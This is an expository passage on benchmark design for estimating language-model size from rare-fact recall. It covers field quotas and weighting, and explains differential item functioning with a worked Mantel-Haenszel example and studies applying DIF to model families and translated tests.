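A designer can also reduce the error from any one field by capping its share of the questions. Li's researchers are very unevenly distributed, with 62 in computer security and six in data mining. If Li added machine learning as a fifteenth field and divided the 345 questions equally, each field would have 23. A model with a 30-point advantage in machine learning would then gain about seven correct answers, or half a percentage point of overall accuracy, and its estimated size would be about 7% too high.

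This protects against every field, including ones nobody suspects. But the result depends on how the designer divides the subject. Machine learning, computer vision and natural language processing get three shares if they count as separate fields, but only one if they count as a single field.

Equal shares don't make subjects equally difficult, either. The benchmark *Head-to-Tail* divides each list separately to avoid comparing film votes with scholars' publications, but an obscure film may still appear in many more documents than an obscure scientist.

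Benchmarks can set fixed shares for types of fact as well as for fields. At one stage, all of Li's Wikidata questions in tiers 6 and 7 asked for a founding year. After an audit, the questions covered 16 types of fact, including river mouths, film directors and sculptors, so the score depended less on how often people write down founding years.

Other designers let the source material determine the mix of fields. ElephantBench covers 22 fields, but Pan and colleagues report that news and public information make up 39.4% of its questions, while the 16 smallest fields together make up 23.2%. Giving questions in small fields more weight than those in large ones could make every field count equally, but the score would be less precise because it would depend heavily on a few questions. Weighted this way, ElephantBench's 1,094 questions would give a score no more precise than one from about 450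 equally weighted questions.

### Differential item functioning

Weights and fixed shares limit the effect of an uneven field, but they don't detect one. Educational testers have a method for detecting uneven questions. When boys do better than girls on a mathematics question, the question may favour boys, or the boys who took the test may be better at mathematics. Testers therefore compare boys and girls of equal ability. If a difference remains, the question shows differential item functioning, or DIF. *DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992) explains how the American testing organisation ETS looks for DIF with the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, which sorts people by ability and compares the groups within each level.

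Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, applies the procedure to a 31-question mathematics test taken by 755 girls and 745 boys. Boys did better than girls on question 26 (36% right, against 30%), but among students with similar total scores, the boys' odds of a right answer (the number right divided by the number wrong) were only 1.1 times the girls', a difference chance could easily explain. Boys also did better on question 20 (28% right, against 16%), and among students with similar total scores, their odds were still almost 1.9 times the girls'.

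For language models, the useful comparison is between closed models and the open models behind Li's calibration curve, because a difference in exposure between those two groups would bias the size estimates. The steps are:

1. Score every model on questions that have nothing to do with machine learning.
2. Put models with similar scores into the same band.
3. In each band, count how many closed and open models answer a machine-learning question correctly.
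4. Combine the bands into a single ratio, α.

In each band, let *A* be the number of closed models that are right and *B* the number that are wrong. Let *C* and *D* be the same numbers for open models, and *T* the total number of models in the band. Then

α = Σ(*A* × *D* / *T*) / Σ(*B* × *C* / *T*)

where Σ means adding up the results for all the bands. If α is 1, the two groups do equally well at equal overall scores, and if it is above 1, the closed models do better. The table shows an invented example with 60 closed and 60 open models.

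| Score on other questions | Closed, right (*A*) | Closed, wrong (*B*) | Open, right (*C*) | Open, wrong (*D*) | *A* × *D* / *T* | *B* × *C* / *T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 7 | 5 | 25 | 1.875 | 0.875 |
| Middle | 12 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 3.600 | 1.600 |
| High | 27 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 1.350 | 0.600 |
| Total | 42 | 18 | 21 | 39 | 6.825 | 3.075 |

Overall, 70% of the closed models and 35% of the open ones answer correctly, so the closed models' odds of a correct answer are 4.3 times as high. But the closed models in this example are also stronger in general. Comparing models with similar scores gives α = 6.825 / 3.075, or about 2.2. In a score band where half the open models answer correctly, we would expect about 69% of the closed ones to do so.

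ETS converts the ratio to a scale on which no difference is zero:

Δ = −2.35 × ln α

Here Δ is −1.87, and the minus sign means the question is harder for the open models. ETS treats values between −1 and 1 as negligible and values beyond ±1.5 as large. This difference is large, but with only 120 models, chance would produce one at least as big about 13% of the time, so a single question is not enough evidence.

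To combine many machine-learning questions, a tester can use logistic regression, which relates the probability *p* of a right answer to a model's score and group:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × group + β₃ × score × group

The group variable is 1 for closed models and 0 for open ones. Testers first fit the equation without its last term, so that β₂ measures the closed models' advantage and e^β₂ has the same meaning as α. Testers then add the last term to see whether the advantage changes with the score, as it might if weak models can't store the extra facts. The analysis also has to allow for each model answering many questions, because a hundred answers from one model are less informative than one answer from each of a hundred models.

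DIF detects only differences between groups. If every developer's corpus contained the same extra text about machine learning, α would be 1 even though the facts were more common than they looked. This isn't a problem for estimating size, because equal exposure cancels out, but it means DIF can't replace document counts for measuring how rare a fact is.

The choice of questions for the overall score also matters. Briggs points out that if every question on a test favours one group, no comparison within the test can reveal it. For example, if closed models were trained on more text about all of computer science, comparing models with equal scores on Li's other researcher questions would hide most of the advantage. Using the Wikidata questions instead would avoid this, but some closed models often refuse to answer. If they refuse more readily when asked about people than about bridges, they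 would appear to know less about researchers than they do. Trying both sets of questions would be sensible.

### DIF in tests of language models

In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) looked for DIF between five model families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma. They used individual answers from thousands of public models on five benchmarks, including MMLU. Their equation resembles the logistic regression above, but it describes each model's abilities with 8 to 128 numbers, depending on the benchmark, instead of a single score, so an ordinary difference in skill is less likely to look like DIF.

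For each question, they measured the gap between the best- and worst-performing model families, after allowing for ability. Within each subject and level of difficulty, they kept the half of the questions with the smallest gaps. They then weighted these questions to preserve the original mix, so if a group of 40 questions shrank to 20, each remaining question counted double. They selected questions using models from one set of uploaders and ranked models from another, to avoid favoring the models being ranked.

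The overall rankings hardly changed, and 2.5–4.2% of comparisons between models from different families reversed. But among pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other, 31–47% reversed on four of the benchmarks, 17 to 29 percentage points more than when the researchers kept a random half. The fifth benchmark showed no such effect. No family gained on every benchmark.

DIF between families therefore seems real, but large enough to matter only when two models are nearly tied, and Li's size estimates are much too imprecise for such close comparisons. The five benchmarks mostly test reasoning and fairly common knowledge, though, so DIF might be larger on rare facts.

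Uneven questions are easier to find than to explain. Zheng and Yang had two language models compare 250 uneven questions with similar ordinary ones, without knowing which was which, and no broad type of content reliably distinguished them. They also warn that DIF alone doesn't justify removing a question. Maeda and Lu (2025) give one reason why in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*. They studied 42,180 questions written for American school tests and found that many of the words associated with DIF came from minor topics that the tests were meant to cover. A model that does unusually well on machine-learning questions may likewise know more about machine learning, which should count in its favour unless the test is meant to estimate the model's size.

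The method can also compare versions of the same test. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 models mathematics problems and MMLU questions in several languages. They used the questions whose difficulty varied least between languages to put the versions on a common scale, then looked for others that became unexpectedly easy or hard in translation. They found that the changes in difficulty came from particular questions, not from a language as a whole. A tester could likewise compare subjects by setting the scale with questions on which closed and open models behave alike, then testing the machine-learning questions against it.

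### Open corpora and closed models

For models with a public training corpus, such as Olmo, counting documents is the best method, because it measures how rare each fact is in the text the model learned from. Comparing researchers in machine learning with researchers in other fields who have similar counts would then show whether machine learning still has an advantage.

Nobody outside the company can do this for a closed model. Counts from an open corpus can still help designers choose questions, since Kandpal and colleagues found that trivia facts that are common in one corpus are largely common in others. This hasn't been tested for facts that appear in only a few documents, so a designer should also give each field a modest share of the questions and publish scores with and without machine learning. The designer can then use DIF to check whether closed models as a group have an advantage,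 because it needs only their answers.

A single closed model is harder to check. One could predict its machine-learning score from its other answers and compare the prediction with its actual score. With the 52 machine-learning questions in the earlier illustration, the margin of error would be about 14 points for a model that gets half of them right, so the comparison could reveal an advantage of 30 points but not one of 8.

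Some of this work could start now with the answers Pine AI has released. The Stanford AIMS catalogue appears to list answers from 170 models. Li's questions leave out machine learning, but anyone could use the answers to test whether closed models have an advantage in computer security or programming languages. If even those fields showed large differences, excluding only machine learning would make little sense.
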